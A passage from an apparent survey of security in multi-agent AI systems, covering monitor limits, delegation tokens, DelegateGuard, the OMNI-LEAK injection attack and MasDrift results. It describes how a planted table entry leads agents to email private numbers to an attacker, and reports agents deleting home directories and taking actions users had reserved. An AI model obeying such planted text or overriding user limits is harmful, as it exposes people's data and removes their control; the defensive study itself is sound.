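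A monitor can do better if false alarms are acceptable. For example, it could block every message after the agent has read the reasons, but this would also block nearly all harmless messages. Comparing runs also works, but if the agent's behaviour is random, the comparison gives only statistical evidence, because a harmless agent may also offer different slots by chance.

The theorem applies only if the policy leaves the agent some freedom, so another way to avoid its result is to remove that freedom. If the company requires the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot, the reason can no longer influence the offer, and a monitor can check the offer in a single run.

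Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six existing safeguards, judging them by their published designs without running the code. CaMeL's design covers five of eight kinds of failure, and Fides's covers seven. None of the six safeguards compares one run with another, so all of them miss the calendar leak.

### The tests with models

Pandey and colleagues then asked nine language models to judge ten versions of the calendar example, three times each. When the models saw one action at a time, eight of them blocked none of the 30 cases. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3, but it also blocked 1 of 30 harmless controls. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in 30 of 30 cases, so general leniency doesn't explain the misses.

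When shown both runs together, eight judges caught the leak 30 times out of 30, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it 17 times. The failure to catch it in single runs illustrates the theorem more than it tests the models, because no single run contained the evidence. The success with pairs is harder to interpret, since a judge that flagged every pair would also score 30 out of 30. How a difference between runs is defined also matters a great deal. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that narrow comparisons miss leaks through other parts of a reply, while broad ones flag most harmless traffic.

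A test with a live agent concerned a different failure, exceeding a total limit on the calendar information the agent could share. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, while another model, Gemma-4, never did. With Qwen3-30B, a guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose left 20 failures, which is no measurable improvement. A guard that added up everything disclosed so far left no failures and blocked none of the harmless runs. A monitor can therefore catch this failure within a single run if it keeps track of earlier disclosures, whereas catching the earlier calendar leak requires comparing runs.

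Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the calendar leak. They kept the free and busy times fixed, changed only the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 trials. A first analysis had reported a leak because it relied on a program that counted a word in the replies, but the model had offered the same slots in both conditions.

### From one agent to several

Pandey and colleagues study a single agent. The failure they describe arises across actions and across runs, not between agents, so their theorem is not a composition result like McCullough's. It still extends to several agents, because a team can be treated as one system. A log of every message between the agents still records only a single run of the team, so a central monitor that reads everything has the same limit as a monitor of one agent.

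Central monitoring helps enforce the limit on total disclosure. If three agents each keep their own count, each can stay below the limit while the team exceeds it, and a shared count prevents this. More agents also mean more to monitor. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes each added agent as a new party that a sensitive value can reach even without an attacker.

Comparing runs takes more work with several agents. To replay a team's work with a different secret, an auditor has to restore the shared memory to its earlier state and then rerun every agent. Otherwise, notes from the first run may affect the second, and the auditor can't tell whether the changed secret caused any difference between them.

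### How much the results prove

The tasks in these experiments are synthetic and the formal models behind them are small, so the experiments provide only limited evidence of how often such leaks occur in real offices, which nobody has measured. These limitations don't weaken the theorem, which assumes only that the policy leaves the agent some freedom.

A more serious difficulty is that people have to write the policy by hand. They must decide which data the agent may use and which parts of its reply matter, and Pandey and colleagues accept that this can take a lot of judgement. A badly written policy makes an auditor look for the wrong differences, as the false signal from Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows. But monitoring single runs is inadequate under any policy that leaves the agent some freedom.

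Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak, so one could object that good models may make the problem unimportant. There is indeed little evidence of this kind of hidden influence in current models. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) changed a person's income in otherwise identical tasks for two DeepSeek models that were not allowed to use it, and found no systematic effect on the models' other choices in 60 calls.

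The same study's results on open disclosure are less reassuring. Dong and colleagues gave models a profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation, told them not to pass these on, and in most cases added a memo with a request for the values or a claim that they were required. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied at least one forbidden value into a tool call in 14 of 18 such sessions. The sample is small, and a monitor could catch such copying in a single run, but the result shows that a model's good behaviour on one task doesn't carry over to another. Pandey and colleagues similarly note that the calendar in their own study stayed private because the model behaved well, and that no monitor of single runs could have guaranteed that privacy.

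Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each reply from the authorised data alone, which prevents unauthorised disclosure and so avoids the problem of detecting it. The model that writes to the team would see the free and busy times but not the reasons for them. The disclosure theorem for one agent then applies to the calendar as it did to the document store. This method requires an extra run of the model and makes the assistant less useful, since it can't suggest moving an unimportant appointment without knowing which ones are unimportant.

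Splitting the work between two agents does not by itself stop unauthorised data from influencing the output. Suppose a calendar agent reads everything, including the reasons for appointments, and sends a writing agent a few free slots to offer. The writing agent never sees the reasons, but they may have affected which slots the calendar agent chose. To prevent this, an ordinary program has to extract the complete list of free and busy times. Everything else that reaches the writing agent, including messages and stored notes, must also come only from authorised data.

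## Delegation: whose authority an agent acts with

In a single-agent system, the retrieval monitor applies the permissions of the person who typed the question, but in a system of several agents, the request often comes from another agent. When Ana asks the writing agent for a pay review, and that agent requests the figures from the retrieval agent, the monitor could apply Ana's permissions, those of either agent, or some combination.

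### Delegation, impersonation and sending data

Delegation means that one principal passes authority to another, which then acts on its behalf. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An access token is data that a program presents to prove what it may do. If the retrieval agent impersonates Ana, the file store can't tell the agent from Ana. If Ana delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity. The token can then name both, so the store can apply rules to the pair and the log can show that the agent acted for Ana.

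A handoff can also pass on data without any authority. If the retrieval agent sends the mailing agent a paragraph about salaries, the mailing agent gains no right to open the salary file. If it sends a token for the file instead, the mailing agent can open the file but hasn't read any of it yet. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) builds this separation into a permission system for agents. Agents may exchange messages, but an agent that receives one can open files only with its own permissions. Rules on delegation therefore limit what agents can fetch and do, but not what happens to data that one agent has already sent to another.

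Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation between agents is often implicit. A developer who gives three agents the same password has delegated access to everything it unlocks to all three, for any task, perhaps without thinking of it as delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists more limited forms of delegation. Ana could delegate only some of her rights, or make them depend on a condition, such as the agent running inside the company network. She could also limit how many agents the authority may pass through. For sensitive rights, the company could require several people to approve the delegation.

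### Three rules for the same request

Suppose the company also has a payroll file that even Ana may not read. The permissions are

Ana = {handbook, salary}

Retriever = {handbook, salary, payroll}

Mailer = {handbook}

Ana gives the retrieval agent a task, and the retrieval agent passes part of it to the mailing agent. Which files each agent can open depends on the monitor's rule.

| Rule | Retriever, working for Ana | Mailer, working for Ana through the retriever |
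|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses its own permissions | handbook, salary, payroll | handbook |
| Each agent uses Ana's permissions | handbook, salary | handbook, salary |
| Each agent uses the intersection along the chain | handbook, salary | handbook |

If agents use their own permissions, Ana can get the payroll file by asking the retriever for it, and Ben can get both the payroll and the salary file. This breaks the retrieval guarantee. If agents use Ana's permissions, the guarantee holds, but the mailer can now open the salary file, which the company had good reason to keep from an agent that reads outside email and can send messages anywhere. Using the intersection, meaning only the permissions that both the agent and the user have, avoids both problems.

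Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states the intersection rule for chains of any length. Let S₀ be the user's permissions and Role(i) the permissions that the company gives to agent i. Then agent i works with

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Role(i).

An intersection is a subset of each set that goes into it, so Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ at every handoff. By induction, Sₙ ⊆ S₀, so the last agent in the chain can open only what the user may read. Software outside the agents has to compute these sets, because an agent under an attacker's influence could report any set. The chain also has to start with the right user, and systems can lose track of the user even without an attack.

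The intersection can be too small. Suppose Ana asks when the next payday is, and the date is in the payroll file, which she is not allowed to open. The company may be willing to let her know the date, but no agent working for her can look it up. The intersection can also be too large. If Ana asks about parking, the retriever can still open the salary file, because both she and the retriever have permission. An example from the 1970s shows that the first problem is not rare.

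### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

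Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources and it had no way to specify which one to use when it opened a file. It wrote the statistics on the company's authority, and should have written the debugging output on the user's.

None of the three rules solves this. With its own permissions, the compiler overwrites the billing file. With the user's permissions, it can't write to the statistics file, because users have no access to that file either. The intersection of the two sets of permissions also excludes the statistics file. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

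Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't pass one for the billing file unless they already held it. The compiler would then never have to check whether a file name was acceptable.

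An LLM agent is easier to confuse than a compiler, because any text it reads may influence which file or recipient it picks. Capabilities limit it to the rights someone gave it for the task, but an injected instruction, like the one on the handbook page, can still make it misuse those rights.

Suresh and Gao address part of this by checking where the details of an action come from. Their system refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, but accepts a recipient the user named. In 949 attacks from AgentDojo, it cut the success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, by about 3 and 7 percentage points respectively. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used details the policy had not marked as sensitive. AgentDojo uses a single agent, so these figures don't measure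 what happens when one agent hands work to another.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

Capabilities also solve the parking problem, because an agent can pass on less authority than it holds. Under the rule of attenuation, it can never pass on more. The intersection rule also ensures this, but it narrows authority only to what each agent's role allows. With capabilities, an agent can narrow it further, to what the subtask needs.

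Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, show how to enforce attenuation with a little cryptography. A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. The calculation uses HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. The file store has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with a random identifier n and the signature

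s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

Whoever holds the macaroon can add caveats c₁ and c₂, each time using the previous signature as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Suppose the retrieval agent holds a macaroon for all HR files. It adds the caveats "salary file only" and "read only", and sends the writing agent n, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The writing agent can add a third caveat using s₂ as the key. To remove "read only", it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. When the writing agent requests the file, the store recomputes the signatures from K and allows the request only if the last signature matches and every caveat holds.

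The retrieval agent can do this without contacting the store. This is why *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons for teams of agents, which may split a task many times in quick succession. One weakness of macaroons is that anyone who steals one can use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular holder. Another is that only the issuing service can verify them.

Systems differ in which limits an agent can tighten when it delegates a token. In AGENTCAP, a delegated token must keep the same action and resource as the original, and only the number of uses, the lifetime and the number of further handoffs can shrink. An agent can't turn a token for the HR folder into one for a single file, so the policy has to provide a separate token for that file.

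In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated what a compromised agent could reach. Both work for VotalAI, which sells security software for agents. They generated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 combinations of tools and resources. When agents passed on one broad token unchanged, the compromised agent could use all 8,100 combinations. With attenuation, it could use 1.5 on average. These figures mostly reflect how the simulation was set up, since 8,100 is the size of the environment and 1.5 is the average size of a subtask. But they illustrate how attenuation keeps the damage from growing as the company adds tools.

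### Withdrawing authority

Suppose Ana cancels the pay review while the writing agent's part of it is waiting in a queue. An hour later the agent starts work with a token that is still valid. Revocation, the withdrawal of authority, has to reach every agent that received authority from the cancelled task. However, Jones and colleagues note that exchanging one token for another creates no tight link between them, so revoking the old one does not in general revoke the new one.

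Birgisson and colleagues list four approaches to revoking tokens. A service can issue tokens that expire quickly, require recent evidence that a token is still valid, check a central list of revoked tokens, or split the authority so that the holder has to collect fresh parts of it. Short lifetimes are the simplest, but a cancelled task stays authorised until the token expires, and a long task needs repeated renewals. AGENTCAP instead checks every token in the chain whenever an agent uses one, so revoking an early token also stops the agents further down. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds.

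Revocation affects only future operations. If the writing agent has already read the salary file, the figures remain in its context and in any notes it has saved.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, combine capabilities, attenuation and revocation in one monitor for teams of agents. An ordinary program called the adapter turns the user's request into a first grant, and every later grant descends from it. A grant has seven parts:

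G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

For Ana's pay review, the grants could look like this.

| Part | Meaning | Retrieval agent | Writing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, holder | Who may use the grant | Retrieval agent | Writing agent |
| p, purpose | What the work is for | pay-review | pay-review/draft |
| L, labels | Kinds of data the holder may move | handbook, salary | salary |
| O, operations | What the holder may do | read, transform, send, delegate | transform, send |
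| S, sinks | Where the holder may send data | Ana, writing agent | Ana |
| d, depth | How many further handoffs may follow | 1 | 0 |
| r, revocation | Whether someone has revoked the grant | No | No |

For this example to work, the first grant has to list the writing agent as a sink, because a message to another agent also moves data. The labels come from the software that connects the system to each data source, not from the agents.

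Before an agent moves any data, it has to propose the action to the monitor. The proposal gives the agent hₐ, the purpose pₐ, the operation oₐ, the labels of the data Lₐ and the sink sₐ. The monitor allows the action only if all of these conditions hold:

- hₐ = h
- pₐ is p or a sub-purpose of p
- oₐ ∈ O
- Lₐ ⊆ L
- sₐ ∈ S
- nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it descends from

An agent can also ask the monitor to create a grant G′ for another agent. The monitor does so only if the parent grant G is still active, has a depth above zero, and satisfies these conditions:

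- p′ is p or a sub-purpose of p
- L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O and S′ ⊆ S
- d′ < d

Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. If Ana cancels the pay review, the writing agent can't send its draft, even if the agent starts work much later.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove an invariant, a statement that remains true whatever the agents do. Whenever an agent moves data through the monitor, an unbroken chain of active grants leads from the user's first grant to the agent's own. No grant in the chain is wider than the one before it, and the last one allows the action.

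The proof is by induction over the events that the monitor handles. A grant is well founded if a chain of grants leads to it from a first grant, with none wider than the one before. The monitor starts with no grants, so it holds none that fail this condition. For the inductive step, we assume that every grant the monitor holds is well founded and consider the next event.

1. If the adapter adds a first grant, that grant is a chain of length one.
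2. If the monitor creates a grant for another agent, it has checked that the new grant is no wider than its parent. The parent is well founded by assumption, so adding the new grant to the parent's chain gives a suitable chain.
3. If the monitor revokes a grant or rules on an action, it neither adds a grant nor widens one.

So every grant is always well founded. The monitor allows an action only after checking that the whole chain is active and that the last grant covers the action, which completes the proof.

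It follows that Lₐ ⊆ L₀ and sₐ ∈ S₀, where L₀ and S₀ belong to the first grant. No agent can send data to a place the first grant doesn't include, however many handoffs there are. The proof assumes nothing about the models, so the result holds even if an attacker controls all of them. Like the retrieval guarantee, it applies to each operation separately, so adding agents doesn't weaken it. But it covers only operations that go through the monitor, and it takes the labels and the first grant as given.

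### How much the tests add

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office tasks, such as sorting email and reviewing code. They combined each task with three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation: sending data to an outside address, creating a wider grant, and acting after a revocation. The monitor blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 harmless versions of the tasks. They acknowledge that the blocking is guaranteed by construction. Every violation breaks one of the monitor's conditions, so any correct implementation would block it.

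A second experiment let agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (0.844) without the monitor and in 9 of 45 (0.20) with it. The agents also completed all 45 harmless runs with the monitor on. All nine leaks with the monitor were in code review, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. Each of the five tasks had nine attacked runs, so code review leaked every time. The rate of 0.20 therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks and doesn't predict how often a company's own tasks would leak.

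In a separate set of 26 attacks, a plain list of permitted destinations prevented outside leaks as well as DelegateGuard did. Both let through the same three attacks, again in code review. They differed in ten further cases, all of which the list allowed and DelegateGuard blocked. In five of these, an agent tried to act after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

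Most worryingly, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded when the researchers added one outside web address to the first grant, as an administrator might for convenience. The 15 that failed all relied on revoked grants. The invariant held in all 30 successful attacks, because the first grant did allow that address. When the researchers instead left out the permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 harmless tasks. Staff would notice that mistake within minutes, but an unnecessary address causes no trouble until somebody exploits it.

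Someone therefore has to get the first grant right for every request. The prototype uses a fixed template for each type of task, which works for routine jobs, but Ana writes her requests in ordinary language and they may not fit a template. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest asking the user, or applying a company rule, before adding any new outside destination.

### A permitted channel that outsiders can read

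The leaks in code review follow from a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues prove as their Proposition 1. It applies to any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores the content and length of the message. If a grant allows messages to a sink that outsiders can read, the monitor will also allow a message that carries a secret to that sink.

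To prove this, take a harmless message m to s that the monitor allows. Let m′ be a message that contains the secret but has the same holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants. The monitor's decision f depends only on those six things, so

f(m′) = f(m) = allow.

The message m′ therefore reaches s, where an outsider can read the secret.

The weak point is the assumption that m′ can have the same labels as m. It holds in the researchers' attack tests, where agents label their own messages, so a hijacked agent can declare that a message contains nothing confidential. If software outside the agents computed the labels, as in Fides, a message containing salary data would carry the salary label, and the monitor would block it wherever the grant excludes that label. The proposition would then apply only to secrets whose labels the grant allows at s.

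Such cases are still common. Suppose HR lets the mailing agent post job adverts on a public website, and each advert includes a pay range calculated from the salary file. The grant has to allow data with the salary label to reach the website. The monitor then can't distinguish the pay range from the exact salary of the head of sales.

Checking the content helps only partly. Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked every message containing the secret. Nothing leaked, but the filter also blocked four of the five harmless tasks, because their purpose was to deliver confidential data to people entitled to it. Using the filter only for public sinks would avoid most of these false alarms, but an attacker could still disguise the secret, as in the meeting proposed for 7 May. For the adverts, having an ordinary program calculate the pay range and giving the mailing agent nothing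 else from the salary file would be safer. That is a declassification, and somebody at the company has to authorise it.

### A privileged session turned against its owner

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that succeeds even though the database's access control works correctly. An orchestrator takes questions from employees and can call a database agent, which turns questions into queries, and a notification agent, which sends email. The database has a public table and a private table of employees' social security numbers. If the user lacks the privilege to read the private table, the database agent can't read it either, or even find out that it exists. The attacker lacks that privilege but can get text into the public table.

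The attacker plants an instruction there. Later, a privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in, and the database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer. The agent then fetches the private numbers, which it may do because it is working for a privileged user. Its reply leads the orchestrator to have the notification agent email the numbers to the attacker. The retrieval guarantee still holds, because the user may read everything the database agent fetched. The team has become a confused deputy, using the privileged user's authority on behalf of an attacker who lacks it.

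The researchers ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models, varying the planted text, the question and the size of the database. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct data reached the attacker's address.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | About 1 in 4 to 1 in 9, depending on the setup |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 1 in 9 to 1 in 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | About 1 in 17 to 1 in 56 |
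| o4-mini | 1 in 3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None |

Attackers who knew the layout of the database did only slightly better than those who didn't, and the size of the database made little difference. Naik and colleagues warn that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could expose the data of a company with 100 employees within five days. This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because it assumes that each employee asks about one question a day and that every question brings up the planted text.

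Tests of a single agent are a poor guide to whether a team will be more or less secure. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in 6 to 16 attempts. The database agent had rephrased the planted instruction, and the orchestrator no longer recognised it as suspicious. In another experiment, the attacker wanted the private data copied into the public table instead of emailed. Claude Sonnet 4 never did this when it worked alone as the database agent. With an orchestrator in front of it, also running Claude Sonnet 4, the attack succeeded between once in 78 and once in 500 attempts. Other models showed no consistent pattern as the number of agents changed.

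The intersection rule wouldn't prevent the theft, because both the privileged user and the database agent may read the private table. A grant limited to what the question requires would prevent it. Finding someone's department requires only reading the public table and replying to the user, so a monitor like DelegateGuard would refuse both the private query and the email. Even if the user had asked the team to email private data to the company's accountant, the grant would allow email only to the accountant's address. The protection fails if the grant allows email to any address, which is a tempting setting for a notification agent.

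All five models date from 2025, and newer ones differ widely. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the setup with new attacks and scored each attack by the share of private data it exposed. Without added protection, the average was 0.1% for GPT-5.6-Terra and similarly low for Muse-Glimmer-30B, but 16.3% for Grok-4.3. The paper's own safeguards, which include a second model that checks messages and tool calls, reduced Grok-4.3's score to 0.1%. These scores aren't comparable with the success rates in the table, because they also count partial leaks. Low scores on a fixed set of attacks also don't show that a model would withstand an attacker who keeps adapting, as Peters-Gill and colleagues caution about their own tests.

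Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran the OMNI-LEAK setup with CaMeL on every agent, using GPT-5.2, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are weak evidence, since an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all five in about 24% of such tests. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the database agent plans its queries before it reads any data, so text in the public table can't add a query for the private one.

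But they also prove that protecting each agent in this way can't secure a whole team. The proof covers any hierarchy in which agents call other agents as tools. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If this agent can call another, some user request will make it fetch the text and include it in the other agent's instructions. If it can't, some user request will make its caller get the text from it and then call it again with instructions that include the text. In both cases, an agent receives untrusted text as an instruction. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to carry out such requests, and companies use agents because they are this flexible.

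The separate channels for instructions and data close this gap, because software rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, they lowered the success rate of the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by less than one percentage point compared with CaMeL on each agent. CaMeL itself had already lowered their success rate by 13.4 points.

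## How a user's limits get lost between agents without an attacker

The OMNI-LEAK attack requires somebody to plant an instruction, but a team of agents can also overstep its user's wishes without an attacker. Suppose Ana asks the agents to draft the pay-review letters and to send nothing until she has checked them. The mailing agent has an email tool because its job is to send email. If the instruction to wait reaches it in a vaguer form, or not at all, it may send the letters before she has checked them.

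### Permission without authorisation

The mailing agent has permission to send the letters, meaning that its call to the email tool would succeed. It lacks authorisation, because Ana doesn't want the letters sent as part of this task. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) writes P for the set of actions that the platform permits an agent and D for the subset that its assignment covers. A violation is an action that changes something and lies in P but not in D.

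P is usually much larger than D, because companies grant permissions by role and assign work by task. Kanchi argues that no organisation reissues its access policies for every piece of work, so workplaces rely on people to stay within their assignments. Systems such as DelegateGuard are designed to shrink P to D for each task.

In July 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex deleted most of the files in the investor Matt Shumer's Mac home directory after he gave it a clean-up task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent reviewing the work reportedly made a mistake about the value of $HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, and ran a delete command on the whole directory.

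Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, explained that the deletions mostly happened when users had switched on full access and were running Codex without the sandbox that confines it or the automatic review of risky actions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine $HOME as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. These users had given Codex permission to delete anything, but they hadn't authorised it to delete their home directories. Sottiaux agreed, in a passage reproduced by Slashdot, that Codex should not behave like this even with full access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day before Shumer's loss, reports that the model has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates are low.

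*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a real case of a limit getting lost between agents. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't support this, because it describes a wrong file path, not a forgotten instruction. A closer case appears in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Developer Joey Kudish said that the model finished its task and then began an unrequested clean-up. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting the home directory. The error at that handoff was in the path, not in a limit that Kudish had set.

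### Measuring authorisation drift

Xu and colleagues treat a request as a goal plus a boundary. The boundary contains the actions the user reserves, the sensitive data and who may receive it, and a sentence stating the main constraint. After each handoff, the constraint is preserved, weakened or absent in what the next agent receives. Authorisation drift occurs when an agent that should act under the constraint receives it weakened or not at all. A supervisor weakens the constraint, for example, by telling the mailing agent that Ana has already approved the letters.

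The MasDrift benchmark contains 600 office tasks from finance, human resources, healthcare and five other fields. In each task, the user asks for some preparation but reserves the final steps. For example, the agents should check pending payments against purchase orders and draft a batch, but pay nobody until the user approves. They have tools for both the preparation and the payment. On average, a task has about four required steps and three reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. The benchmark has no planted instructions or malicious agents, so any violation comes from ordinary work.

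Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two, four or eight peers, and with hierarchies of one, two or three levels of supervisors above the workers. They also tried the four-peer network and the two-level hierarchy with specialised roles, making nine conditions in total. Five of the six model configurations used the same model for every agent. The sixth used GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, as the lead agent and GPT-5.4 Nano, a cheaper one, for the others.

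The paper reports a total of 90,000 runs, including those with defences. Its counts of lost constraints imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ran on 200 tasks instead of 600, so the true total is probably closer to 80,000. This makes Sol's figures less precise but doesn't affect the main pattern. The table shows averages over the five configurations that used one model throughout.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with a reserved action | Tasks completed |
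|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peers | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Across all variants, peer networks took reserved actions in 0.7% of tasks and hierarchies in 11.7%. A company that looked only at completed tasks would choose a hierarchy, and going from two levels to three would raise its completion rate by half a percentage point and its violation rate by eight points. Specialised roles didn't help. The two-level hierarchy with specialists took reserved actions in 12.6% of tasks, even though it included a worker whose only job was to check compliance with the user's constraints.

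### A strong lead with weaker workers

The first handoff accounted for 88% of all lost constraints, and for 72% even in three-level hierarchies. The agent that restates the user's request therefore matters more to whether constraints survive than the length of the chain below it.

Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the constraint most often, in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for teams of GPT-5.4 Nano. Yet hierarchies of only Sol took reserved actions in just 1.0% of tasks, because Sol's workers seldom took the final step even when nobody had told them not to. Hierarchies of only Nano took reserved actions in 9.4% of tasks. The rate was higher than for either model alone, at 24.9%, when Sol led and Nano filled every role below it, which is the arrangement a company would pick to save money.

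In one run of the mixed team, a cardiologist asked for a draft consultation note to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol's first instruction, about 1,700 characters long, told the team to mark the note for signature but didn't forbid them to send it. The supervisor below Sol then forwarded an empty message to a worker, which assumed the job included publishing the note. Three workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system.

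The empty message is partly due to the test software, in which a handoff passes on only what the sender wrote immediately before it. Attaching the user's own words to every handoff would avoid this failure without having to pass on the data that earlier agents have read.

### Depth, exposure and disobedience

The rise from 2.7% to 19.8% doesn't prove that depth itself causes violations, because deeper hierarchies also have more agents, handoffs and tool calls. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these factors. The average number of tool calls per task went from 15 with one level of supervisors to 69 with three. If every call carried the same independent risk, this increase alone would raise the violation rate from 2.7% to about 12%. The extra tool calls could therefore account for more than half of the rise in violations.

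Xu and colleagues use the peer networks to argue that extra agents aren't the cause, since eight peers overstepped no more often than two. But the peers could make at most six handoffs, and a network of eight made about ten tool calls per task, the same as a network of two. The comparison shows that having more agents available does no harm, but not what happens when more agents use the tools.

The agents also had different instructions. The single agent was responsible for staying within what the user had asked for, while the workers had to use all relevant tools and finish the job they had received. This difference could explain part of the gap between a single agent and a hierarchy, but not the trend with depth, because workers had the same instructions at every depth.

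Drift, in the strict sense of a constraint getting lost between agents, also explains fewer of the violations than one would expect. With Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level hierarchy, the agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the model that judged the handoffs found a lost constraint in only 1.3%. In at least 32% of tasks, an agent took a reserved action although the judge had found the constraint intact. The judge missed about a sixth of the losses in a validation sample, which is far too few to explain the difference. The agents must often have received the limit and ignored it. Passing on instructions more reliably would help the teams that Sol leads much more than those that Qwen leads.

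### Checking the original request or narrowing a policy

Both defences that Xu and colleagues tested put a monitor between the agents and their tools, so they can also stop an agent that ignores its instructions. Before the work starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tools' names and descriptions, then writes a policy P₀ with one rule per tool. The policy for Ana's letters might look like this:

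| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read file | Salary file, for this pay review | Now |
| Draft letter | Employees in the review | Now |
| Send email | Letters that Ana has checked | After approval |
| Post to website | Outside the task | Never |

The monitor gives each call two scores. The scope score is 0 if the call fits the scope, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The decision follows the stricter score:

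verdict = max(scope score, stage score),

where 0 means allow, 1 means ask the user and 2 means refuse.

The source-anchored defence applies P₀ to every call, however many handoffs came before it. A supervisor that omits Ana's approval can't change the rule for the email tool. The chain-carried defence gives each agent its own policy. At handoff i, the receiving agent gets Pᵢ₊₁, which may keep or tighten any rule in Pᵢ but can't loosen one. The monitor then checks that agent's calls against Pᵢ₊₁.

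The results below are averages over the eight arrangements with several agents. "Source" stands for the source-anchored defence and "chain" for the chain-carried one.

| Model | Reserved actions: none / source / chain | Completion: none / source / chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0% | 94.0% / 94.7% / 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0% | 94.9% / 93.0% / 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0% | 90.1% / 91.2% / 85.1% |
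| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | 84.5% / 80.4% / 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0% | 94.7% / 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0% | 94.2% / 89.7% / 57.9% |

The chain-carried policy stopped almost every violation, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required. In the mixed team, it lowered completion by 36.3 percentage points. The source-anchored check never lowered completion by more than 4.5 points.

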